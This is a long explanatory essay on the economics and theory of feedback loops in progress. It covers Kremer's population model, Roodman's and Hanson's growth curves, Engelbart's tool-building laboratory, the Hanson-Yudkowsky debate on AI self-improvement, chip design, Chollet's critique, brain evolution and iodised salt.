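With an exponent of 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. A population that took 1,000 years to double once would become infinite within 2,000 years of the start of that doubling.

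The loop can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. For other values of λ and β, the exponent for technology is 1 + 3λ − β, which is above 1 whenever the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above one third. The threshold for AI software is higher, at 1, because doubling the software's efficiency only doubles the number of AI researchers, whereas doubling technology supports eight times as many people.

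### A million years of population

Kremer took most of his population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the oldest from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. The growth rates below are averages calculated from those figures.

| Period | World population at the start (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0004% |
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 | 0.03% |
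| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 | 0.21% |
| 1750–1900 | 720 | 0.54% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 | 1.03% |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 | 1.90% |

Kremer found that the annual population growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each extra billion people. This relationship explained 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. When he gave longer periods more weight, the slope hardly changed, but the share of variation explained fell to 62 per cent. The first millennium AD is an exception, since the population was more than three times as large as a thousand years earlier but grew only about a third as fast. Kremer treats setbacks such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests as shocks around a rising trend.

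Taken literally, Kremer's slope implies that world population would become infinite in about 2026. It gives growth of 2.8 per cent a year for the 5.3 billion people alive in 1990. A quantity with an exponent of 2 reaches infinity in a time equal to 1 divided by its current growth rate, which here is about 36 years. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve in 1960 and announced that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, which Kremer presumes was a joke.

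A rising growth rate does not prove that the extra people caused it, because technology might have accelerated by making further advances easier, whatever the population. Kremer answers that this would require an exponent of about 4 on technology if population did not contribute. With that exponent, the doubling of productivity after the Second World War would have made technology grow eight times as fast, which did not happen.

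### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's second test compares regions of the world that were cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between them. For thousands of years, almost no ideas passed between these regions. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced further in the larger regions.

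| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities, farming and calendars, then mainland Australia, and then Tasmania. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of the much smaller Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect on technology, the four regions in the table would have only a 1 in 24 chance of falling in order of land area.

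That is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. The model predicts the regions' order better than their population densities. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer had to assume people were about six times as inventive as his population data implied, and even then the model predicted only about a sixth of the estimated density of the Americas. He attributes some of the error to poor estimates and to the assumption that ideas spread instantly within each region.

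### A curve that reaches infinity in 2047

While Kremer studied population, David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, studied the value of everything the world produces, which also reflects rising incomes. Using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, he found a growth exponent of about 1.55, which means that each doubling of world output raised its growth rate by about 46 per cent. This is less acceleration than Kremer found, but growth was still faster than exponential.

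Roodman also built randomness into the model, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that comes after it. He ran the model many times from the same starting point in 10,000 BC. In some runs output became infinite before 3000 BC, and in others it was still finite in AD 5000. When he started the model from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. That range is valid only if the model has the right form, which is the main thing in doubt.

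Roodman's essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) describes where its model fails. To predict output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, Roodman fitted the model only to data from before each date. Actual output was higher each time than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations, so the Industrial Revolution was more of a break with the past than a smooth curve allows. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

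Roodman does not expect infinite output, partly because innovations take time to spread. Births add an even more obvious delay when the feedback loop depends on them, because a new inventor takes about twenty years to grow up. Ord's result on generation time implies that this delay alone rules out reaching infinity at a finite date. Roodman interprets the 2047 date as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might surge or collapse. When he added natural resources to one simulation, output grew rapidly, exhausted them and crashed.

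### Smooth acceleration or separate phases

All of this depends on estimates of population thousands of years ago. McEvedy and Jones, quoted by Roodman, wrote of their own estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He concluded that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that almost nothing shows that this continued an older trend. A single jump would fit the evidence at least as well.

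The alternative estimates in Kremer's appendix differ widely. For 4000 BC, Deevey estimates 86.5 million people, while McEvedy and Jones estimate 7 million. For about AD 1, estimates range from 133 million to 300 million. Population grew faster between AD 1 and 1500 than in the preceding ten thousand years according to McEvedy and Jones's figures, but more slowly according to the midpoints of John Durand's estimates, which are 300 million people in AD 1 and 510 million in 1500.

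Kremer replies that random errors should hide his pattern rather than create it. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. He also found the pattern in three other data sets. But the errors may not be random if historians filled gaps with assumptions. The sources are also less independent than they look. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's widely used estimates draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500.

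Garfinkel also thinks the model attributes too much early growth to innovation. Farmers who move onto empty land can multiply for centuries using techniques they already have.

A reply to Garfinkel's post accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too poor to use, but argued that a smooth acceleration was still more likely. Growth has kept speeding up since 1500, a period with much better data, and a model with one constant growth rate before a jump and another after it fits that period badly. After following the exchange, Karnofsky wrote in the Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth* that he still considered the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

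The economist Robin Hanson had already divided economic history into separate growth phases in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In his preferred version, the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and about every 900 years under farming. The industrial phase has a doubling time of about 6 years, but Hanson thought the economy was still moving slowly towards that rate and was doubling about every 15 years. His curves missed the data by 1.7 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best smooth curve, which went to infinity in 2004. However, Hanson's model has more adjustable numbers, which usually makes a model fit better.

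Hanson's account would weaken the case for the population loop. If growth was exponential within each phase, the exponent was 1, and thousands of years of extra farmers did not make progress any faster. Size might still have mattered at the transitions. Hanson suggests that a new way of growing may become possible only once the economy is large enough, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. He also estimates that after another transition like the earlier ones, the economy would double about every two weeks. That estimate rests on so few past transitions that it is weak as a forecast.

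### How the loop broke

Kremer uses his full model to explain why the acceleration could not last. People can have only so many children, so once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person starts to rise. At first, richer families have more surviving children, which speeds up the loop further, but beyond some level of income they have fewer. Kremer's list of likely reasons includes higher wages that make parents' time more valuable, longer education for children, and better-paid work for women.

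This fall in birth rates is part of the demographic transition. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and, according to Roodman, had halved by 2020. Output kept growing, but people used it to live better instead of to raise more children, so it no longer increased the number of inventors as it had before. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this single change can explain both ten thousand years of acceleration and the last 150 years of steady growth in the leading economies.

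American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, but income per person grew as steadily as before. By Jones's equation, something else must have kept research effort rising. Jones calculates in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that population growth accounts for only about 20 per cent of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, a rising share of people working in research around the world, and a better allocation of people and resources to different kinds of work.

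These sources can keep growth steady for decades, but they run out. As Jones (2002) had pointed out earlier, people cannot spend ever more of their lives in education, and the share of workers doing research cannot pass 100 per cent. When those shares level off, growth should gradually slow towards a rate set by population. It may be slowing already: Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity has risen by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. (The Jones here is Callum, not Charles.)

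Modern research also raises a difficulty for Kremer's account. For the American economy as a whole, Charles Jones puts β at about 3 if λ is 1, so r is one third. If land's share of output is also a third, the population loop produces only ordinary exponential growth. Kremer's estimates implied an r of 2 because he used population growth as a proxy for growth in research effort, but the number of researchers has grown much faster than population. Garfinkel similarly found that estimating the model from more recent data could remove the acceleration. Ideas may have been easier to find in the Bronze Age, or land's share may have been less than a third, but even in theory the loop does not necessarily accelerate growth.

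### More designers or better ones

If Kremer is right, progress can accelerate for thousands of years because there are more designers, even if they are no smarter. On this evidence, Yudkowsky's requirement is too strict as a condition for acceleration, though it may still be a good definition of an intelligence explosion.

The case also shows that whether a technology counts as amplifying depends on what people do with its output, as well as on what it improves. A plough increases the harvest but does not help anyone think. When extra food led to more births, the plough still raised designing capacity by increasing the population. In a rich country today, where more food does not lead to more births, the same plough would only amplify production.

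World population never grew much faster than 2 per cent a year, so Yudkowsky could reply that this acceleration was nothing like an intelligence explosion. But the time and cost of raising children set that limit. It would not apply to workers that a company could copy, such as AI systems, even if they were no cleverer than people.

Jones also argues that education has not allowed better researchers to take the place of more researchers. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, twenty years make one about 2.7 times as productive as someone with no schooling, and the next generation gets the same increase from its own twenty years. For the gains to compound across generations, someone whose parents had twice as much skill would have to learn twice as much from each hour of study, and Jones sees essentially no evidence of that.

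## Writing, science and computers as aids to thought

Every child has to learn to read and count from the beginning, which is one reason the gains from schooling don't compound across generations. When an engineer retires, she takes her training with her, but her successors can start from the notebooks, tables of measurements and software she leaves behind. If such tools help people design better tools, the gains might compound.

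The gains from aids to thought can be large. Few adults can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but many schoolchildren can do it on paper, because they can write down each intermediate result instead of remembering it. Writing therefore raises designing capacity, so it is not an amplifying technology in the way a loom is. Whether it improves the designer is harder to say, because a person who learns to write gains new skills and habits but keeps the same basic brain machinery.

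### Engelbart's plan

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, proposed to set up a loop of this kind on purpose. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he sought to improve the whole system of a trained person and their artifacts, language and methods, rather than the brain itself. Someone with an ordinary brain who grew up without cars, telephones or libraries could not drive through traffic or ask a librarian for a book. Engelbart argued that people think in small steps, and that their culture gives them ways to break a large problem into such steps.

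Because each step depends on others, a minor improvement can have far-reaching effects. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy passages out of old drafts. It would reduce retyping, and a writer who could rearrange drafts easily might also begin to put down thoughts in any order, then keep more elaborate files, and then adopt working methods too complicated to attempt by hand. He also tried the reverse, tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slow and clumsy, and he asked what sort of civilisation people would have built if every pencil had been like that.

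Engelbart's research plan started with computer programmers. Their work is easy to test, since a program either runs correctly or doesn't, and the laboratory would need programmers anyway. Groups of four to six people would build tools to help with the programming that building those tools required. Engelbart called this the regenerative feature of the plan. Later, one team would go on improving the researchers' own tools while another turned the results into systems for everybody else. He expected the gains to be obvious without careful measurement. If they weren't obvious after a year or so, the groups should start to be more scientific about it.

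Doug Engelbart began receiving funds for his own laboratory in 1963, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute. Five years later he demonstrated a working system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. It had a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, most of which they had never seen. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed.

### Why it did not run away

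Engelbart's laboratory became a test case in late 2008, when Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself very fast. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts. ("Foom" is their word for a sudden, local burst of self-improvement.)

Hanson asked his readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest. UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to make the next, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson thought that tools do help improve other tools, and that progress depends on it. But bursts of such mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in history that had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

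Engelbart came closer to this plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. He understood very early what computers could do for their users, and his skilled team worked for years on tools for making tools. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had been able to see modern software. Useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones accumulate slowly among a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why, if that held back UberTool, it wouldn't also hold back a self-improving AI.

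In his reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart had underestimated how much of thinking is unconscious. If Engelbart believed that struggling with the typewriter took up ten times as much of a writer's effort as it really did, a word processor that he expected to make writers 20 per cent more productive would make them only 2 per cent more productive. Most of the effort goes into finding good sentences and arguments, which the brain does through processes that people can't observe in themselves and that better editing tools don't change. Yudkowsky also argued that software can't turn its average user into an Engelbart. His example was the shutdown menu of Windows Vista, which took 43 people at Microsoft more than a year and produced a few hundred lines of unimpressive code.

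He also pointed out that little of the relevant work took place inside the laboratory. Engelbart's team depended on other companies for its chips, its electricity and most of its ideas. If a team produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by half of 1 per cent. In Yudkowsky's account, Engelbart succeeded in a sense, because people all over the world came to use the mouse, but the benefits spread slowly and became part of ordinary economic growth.

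The figures of 20 and 2 per cent are only illustrations, and Hanson challenged the idea behind them. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10 per cent more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that the size of a gain matters less than whether it leads to further gains. His example was an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. A programmer can run it on its own code and perhaps make it 50 per cent faster. Running it again brings no further speedup, because the faster compiler makes the same improvements as the slow one.

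This is a good test, but office work passes it better than the compiler does. A programmer who spends less time waiting for a compiler can spend more time thinking of ways to improve it, so the improvement continues, but only as fast as people have ideas. Engelbart's loop did continue past one round, but slowly, because every round depended on human thought and on thousands of other workplaces.

### Improving the method and improving the brain

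A few days later, Yudkowsky explained what he thought was missing. He divided the work behind any achievement, such as a bridge, into five levels.

| Level | Example | What has improved it in human history |
|---|---|---|
| Object level | The design of a bridge | Engineers applying what they know |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | Research |
| Metaknowledge | Mathematics and the scientific method | People working out better ways to find things out |
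| Cognitive | The brain's own algorithms for seeing or remembering | Natural selection, which has changed little in the last ten thousand years |
| Metacognitive | Whatever designs those algorithms, which for humans is natural selection | No deliberate effort by anyone |

In this scheme, writing, science and computers let the lower levels feed back on one another, but the feedback never reaches the two bottom rows. Knowledge of physics leads to better instruments, which lead to further discoveries in physics. The invention of controlled experiments made later inquiry more productive.

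An AI might close that gap. Suppose someone asks it to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, like writing a chess program. But if the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and do its next task with a better memory. Its object-level work has then become the process that designs its mind. People can learn memory tricks, but they can't rewrite the part of the brain that stores memories.

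Yudkowsky calls human progress weak self-improvement, in which a fixed mind produces better knowledge, methods and tools. He calls an AI's progress strong self-improvement, in which the mind also improves the algorithms it uses to produce them. "Weak" describes the kind of loop, not its effects. Yudkowsky grants that science and professional specialisation sped up progress, but in 2008 he doubted that computers had yet improved human thinking as much as the Scientific Revolution had.

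Yudkowsky then made the much bolder claim that strong self-improvement must either stop almost at once or explode. His example of stopping was EURISKO, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote to discover useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. It improved some of them, used these to make a few more improvements, and then stopped improving. For an AI to get faster at a pace that people could comfortably follow, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely.

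Jones's equation suggests that the middle range is wider than this. When p is close to 1, growth stays nearly exponential for a long time. In the earlier example with p at 1.1, the growth rate only doubled while the technology improved about a thousandfold. With p at 0.9, the rate would halve over the same improvement, so growth would slow but come nowhere near stopping. Bottlenecks and long generation times would make the change even more gradual. The claim also depends on the loop running with little outside help, which has not been true of any industry, and even EURISKO relied on Lenat to steer it.

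Hanson replied that any new thing can look unprecedented or familiar, depending on how one describes it. One way of growing had opened up others before, and he asked why rewriting an algorithm was so different. Yudkowsky answered that a description too coarse to show the new feedback loop is a poor basis for saying that nothing will change. This is fair, but it shows only that the old trends may not continue, not how strong the new loop would be. There is some evidence about that strength for one very important technology.

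### Chips that help to design chips

Engineers at Intel laid out the company's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, by hand. It had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations. Large processors now have tens of billions, too many to lay out by hand. Engineers instead use a special language to describe what a circuit should do. Software running on earlier chips then turns the description into networks of switches, decides where each one goes, plans the wiring and simulates the result to find mistakes before a factory makes the chip.

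So this loop includes the work of design, and it has repeated many times. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimate that the research effort behind those doublings grew 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. They calculated effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the figure includes some equipment as well as people. By this measure, each unit of effort contributed about 7 per cent less to the growth rate every year.

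Forty-three years at this pace is a little over 21 doublings, or roughly a three-millionfold increase. Eighteen times the effort is a little over four doublings. The returns to research effort, r, were therefore about 5. If λ is 1, meaning that researchers don't get in one another's way, β is about 0.2, and with a constant research effort, p would be about 0.8.

With that exponent, if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, it would have managed about ten doublings by 2014 instead of 21, and each doubling would by then have taken almost eight years. Computers helped design computers throughout this period, so the exponent of 0.8 includes whatever they contributed. To make up for a constant research effort, computers would have had to make each unit of effort another 18 times as productive.

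A likely reason is that chips became more complex as the design tools improved. Software that can arrange a million transistors is less helpful when the next chip has two million, with more ways for the parts to interfere with one another. The tools were indispensable, but engineers used much of their power to handle complexity that earlier engineers had never faced.

Yudkowsky explains Engelbart's failure by saying that a small laboratory gets most of its progress from outside, so its own feedback loop is bound to be weak. That can't explain why the chip industry as a whole didn't accelerate, since the industry did most of its own research. The argument about hidden mental work explains this better. People still had to decide what to build, invent new kinds of transistor and work out why a design had failed, and they couldn't do those things a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971.

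The same figures suggest that the loop need not always be weak. An r of 5 is far above 1, so if computers could do all the research, progress could accelerate even if they converted better chips into research quite inefficiently. A three-millionfold increase in transistors would only have to raise research capacity somewhat more than 18-fold. But extrapolating from chips is risky. Bloom and colleagues found milder diminishing returns in chips than in the other cases they studied, and for the whole American economy r is only about one third. Physical limits are also making transistors harder to shrink, and new designs still need factories that take years to build.

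What matters, then, is the share of the work that people still have to do. As with machine tools, instant help with half the work would only double the pace. If software did 90 per cent of design work instantly, design would become ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. People remain the bottleneck until their share is very small. A long and steady history of improving tools is therefore compatible with a sharp acceleration near the end, provided that software can eventually do the last few per cent. (AI coding tools have made that a practical question, because they are now doing parts of the work that earlier software left to people.)

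The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam drew a more sceptical lesson from the chip industry in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014). He argued that Intel is already a kind of superintelligence, because it combines tens of thousands of people with huge amounts of computing power to design better processors, which then run better design software for the next generation. Naam finds it impressive that this has helped keep Moore's law going, but the doubling time has stayed about the same, with no sudden take-off. He also argued that the difficulty of designing a mind may grow much faster than the capability of the minds doing the designing, so that each generation of AI would take longer to produce than the last.

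Bloom and colleagues' figures support Naam's description of Intel. They support his conclusion about AI less strongly, because Intel's loop always ran with a growing number of people. Yudkowsky could argue that the doubling time did not fall because Intel's engineers were no cleverer in 2014 than in 1971.

### Intelligence outside the brain

Naam's claim that a company can be a superintelligence raises a deeper objection. Perhaps people have been improving the designer all along, and Yudkowsky doesn't notice because he counts only the brain as the designer.

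François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made the fullest case for this in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). According to the summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet holds that intelligence is always tied to a particular situation, and that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that the environment currently limits what people can achieve more than the brain does, and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation.

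On this view, a person with an exceptional brain born ten thousand years ago would have lived much as their neighbours did. No individual has ever designed anything more intelligent than themselves. If somebody eventually does, Chollet argued, it will be the product of the accumulated work of billions of people. He therefore accepts that recursive self-improvement happens, but thinks that civilisation as a whole has been improving itself in this way for thousands of years. This does not lead to an explosion, because each improvement creates new bottlenecks. His main example is science, which produces better instruments, mathematics and computers that scientists then use to do more science. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet in Chollet's judgement the rate of important discoveries has been roughly constant. Problems get harder, researchers have more to learn before they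 can contribute, and larger groups spend more time keeping one another informed.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar view in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). Chiang wrote that Newton must already have been extremely intelligent to invent calculus, and that inventing it did not make him more so. Calculus let him solve problems he couldn't solve before, but it mainly benefited the people who learned it afterwards, many of whom could never have invented it. Chiang sees recursive self-improvement in the way a civilisation gains tools for thinking and some of its members use them to invent more. Like Yudkowsky, he notes that a compiler that compiles itself gets faster only once. Yudkowsky concludes that the compiler lacks something a true AI would have, while Chiang takes it as a reason to doubt that any single program will improve itself indefinitely.

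In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that machines have long helped to make better machines, and that their share of the work has been growing. If this were leading towards an explosion of growth, one might expect growth to be speeding up already, but the recent record of the economy and computer hardware gives some reason to doubt that it is. Vinding also thinks that comparisons between humans and chimpanzees mislead people about AI, because a human who grew up alone would not be vastly more capable than a chimpanzee. Humans dominate the planet because they can learn from one another and build on what earlier generations knew.

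Chollet's claim about science depends heavily on how one counts, just as progress in chess looks linear or exponential depending on the scale. Moore's law counts against his general rule that self-improving systems make linear progress, although the exponential growth in chips did require exponential growth in effort. Vinding's evidence that the whole economy is not accelerating is weak evidence about any single industry, since steam had almost no measurable effect on British productivity more than a century after Newcomen. The point about culture is much stronger, because a modern engineer without books, colleagues, instruments or numerals could hardly design anything.

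### Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet

Yudkowsky replied to Chollet within two weeks, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet had complained that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky responded that this was "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". He added that the technology of 2017 would have looked like magic to people in 1517.

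The second comparison helps Chollet at least as much as Yudkowsky, because human brains were the same in 1517 and 2017, and culture and tools account for the whole difference between those years. The comparison with chimpanzees is better evidence that the brain matters, and Yudkowsky had also relied on it in 2008. He argued then that people overlook what the brain's algorithms contribute because every human they meet has nearly the same ones. Seeing what happens when the algorithms differ requires looking at another species.

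Psychologists have tried experiments of roughly this kind. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg brought a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua did better than the boy at some early tasks, but she never learned to speak. Later chimpanzees learned some signs from human teachers, but none went on to take part in human culture as a child does. These chimpanzees had a human environment without the right kind of brain. Vinding's solitary human, who has the brain but not that environment, would not become an engineer either.

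MIRI's reply also mentioned Go, a board game that people have studied for more than two thousand years. Earlier in 2017 the AI company DeepMind had built AlphaGo Zero, which began with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days it could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before, by 100 games to 0. Yudkowsky noted that this involved nothing he would call a self-improving AI. He used Go to show that capability can rise fast without recursive self-improvement, which he regards as only one of several possible causes of a fast rise.

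Go also provides evidence about where intelligence lies. Chollet's view suggests that a system without the accumulated knowledge of Go players should be at a great disadvantage, yet AlphaGo Zero learned without it and surpassed them all. But Go is an unusually favourable case. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero could gain as much experience as it had time for, whereas testing a new transistor requires making one. Chollet could also correctly reply that civilisation supplied the chips and the programmers, but that doesn't explain how the system managed without human players' knowledge of the game.

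### The brain, or the brain with its tools

Part of this dispute is about where a mind ends. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people and should count as part of his mind. If they are right, a better notebook would improve Otto's mind, and every advance in writing, mathematics or software has improved the designers who used it. Engelbart's treatment of a person, artifacts, language and methods as a single unit has much the same implication.

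Redrawing the boundary between engineers and their tools does not settle how fast progress can go. The figures for chips are the same whether one says that the engineers improved or that only their tools did. The factual disagreement is about which input is now scarce. Yudkowsky thinks the fixed brain limits everything else, so a better one would speed up the whole process and keep doing so. Chollet expects that progress with a better brain would soon be limited by experiments, equipment and other people.

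History has tested only the case in which tools improve enormously while the brain stays much the same. Progress rose from almost nothing to several per cent a year, and far more for chips, but a constant number of researchers was not enough to sustain it. Yudkowsky can explain this by saying that the brain was the bottleneck, and Chollet by saying that every self-improving system runs into bottlenecks.

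To separate the two views, someone would have to improve the designers and hold everything else constant. A laboratory could replace its human designers with the same number of much more capable ones, either enhanced people or AI systems, and give them the same computers, experiment budget and access to other people's work. A single jump in output would prove little, since both sides would expect more capable designers to find some improvements that others had missed. It would be more informative to measure how long these designers took to produce better designers, and how long each later generation took to do the same. If each generation took less time than the last to make an equal proportional improvement, the brain was the main constraint, but if the time between generations settled at the time needed to run the experiments, Chollet was right about the bottleneck.

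## Improvements to the human brain

A technology that improved human brains would meet even the strictest version of the requirement, because the designers themselves would become more intelligent. Nobody has run this experiment, but human brains have changed over millions of years of evolution, and perhaps again over the last century with better food and schooling. Whether the technology led to an intelligence explosion would depend on how much better brains improve design and how long they take to produce.

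### What evolution suggests about better brains

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees'. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky treats their evolution as evidence that intelligence does not get steeply harder to improve. Natural selection works blindly, through chance mutations, and it worked in much the same way throughout the history of mammals. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. (He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified".)

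The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being useful, more efficient brains would have shrunk and done the same work on less food. They grew instead, which suggests that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky also thinks that if returns had diminished sharply, other apes would have been catching up with humans, and chimpanzees might have a simple language by now.

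He concludes that intelligence rose at least in proportion to the total selection behind it. If a mind could take over the work of selection and improve itself along the same curve, he expects it to take off. Jones's equation makes this less certain. If doubling the total selection doubles intelligence, r is 1, and a self-improving mind would grow exponentially at a constant rate. If doubling it multiplies intelligence by 2.3, r is 1.2 and p is about 1.17, so growth would accelerate mildly.

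The true figure could also be below 1. As early humans came to compete more with their brains, selection for intelligence probably grew stronger, so each unit of selection may have achieved less than the fossil dates suggest. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably grew stronger but thinks that genetics limits how much less each unit could have achieved. A mutation that gives its carriers 3 per cent more surviving offspring has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, and in a population of 500,000 this takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the chance drops to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If improvements had become much less useful, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

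That calculation limits how far the reproductive benefit of each improvement could have fallen. It is weaker evidence about intelligence itself because, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, a tiny mental advantage can bring many children if everyone wants the cleverest partner. The evolutionary record is decent evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but it is too rough to show whether r is above or below 1.

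### Better brains or accumulated knowledge

Like Vinding, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich credits human success mainly to learning from others. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people build up techniques over generations that no individual could have invented. One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they did not know how the local Aboriginal people made a fern safe to eat. They ate it without preparing it that way, and both men died.

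If Henrich is right, the gap between humans and chimpanzees exists mostly because humans crossed a threshold after which knowledge could accumulate. A species can cross it only once, so a further improvement to the brain might bring much less. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously but answers that humans may be barely over the threshold, since they still cannot copy skills directly between brains. He also asks why printing brought such large gains, long after speech and writing, if the main benefit had already come. But the first 1 per cent of the way may be worth more than all the rest, and he admits that historical growth alone can hardly settle the question.

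Henrich's account also includes a feedback loop through the brain. Once there was useful knowledge to learn, natural selection favoured better learners, who accumulated more knowledge, which made learning even more valuable. This qualifies Yudkowsky's 2008 claim, which Muehlhauser repeats, that the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not. Brains did help produce better brains, but only at the pace of natural selection and without anyone designing them.

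### Iodised salt

A much faster improvement came from iodised table salt. A fetus needs iodine for its brain to develop, and a shortage early in pregnancy damages the brain permanently. Soil and water around the Great Lakes and in the American Northwest contained little iodine. In 1924 American companies began selling iodised salt to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland.

*The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2013) uses military records to estimate how iodisation affected intelligence. Army doctors recorded goitre among recruits in the First World War, which shows where iodine was scarce. In the Second World War, the Army gave recruits an intelligence test and sent a disproportionate share of the high scorers to the Air Forces, which took about 14 per cent of all recruits. For men from the quarter of regions with the most goitre, being born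 just after iodisation raised the chance of joining the Air Forces by 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points, compared with men from other regions.

Feyrer and his co-authors infer from this a gain of about 15 IQ points in the deficient regions, or 3.5 points for the country as a whole. The figure is rough, and they chose it partly because earlier studies had found a similar gap. In their model, a 15-point gain would raise the chance of joining the Air Forces by 4.1 percentage points, and they regard the top of their range as implausibly large. Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues found in *When It Rains It Pours* that the extra iodine also raised incomes by 11 per cent, mostly through better outcomes for young women.

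If scores followed a bell curve in both kinds of region, a gain of this size would raise the share of Americans with an IQ above 130 from about 1.7 to 2.3 per cent, an increase of nearly a third. This is an increase in designing capacity, and it came from a cheap additive. But like the optimising compiler, iodine works only once, because more of it does nothing for people who already have enough. There was also no similar additive left for the extra high scorers to discover.

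### A century of rising test scores

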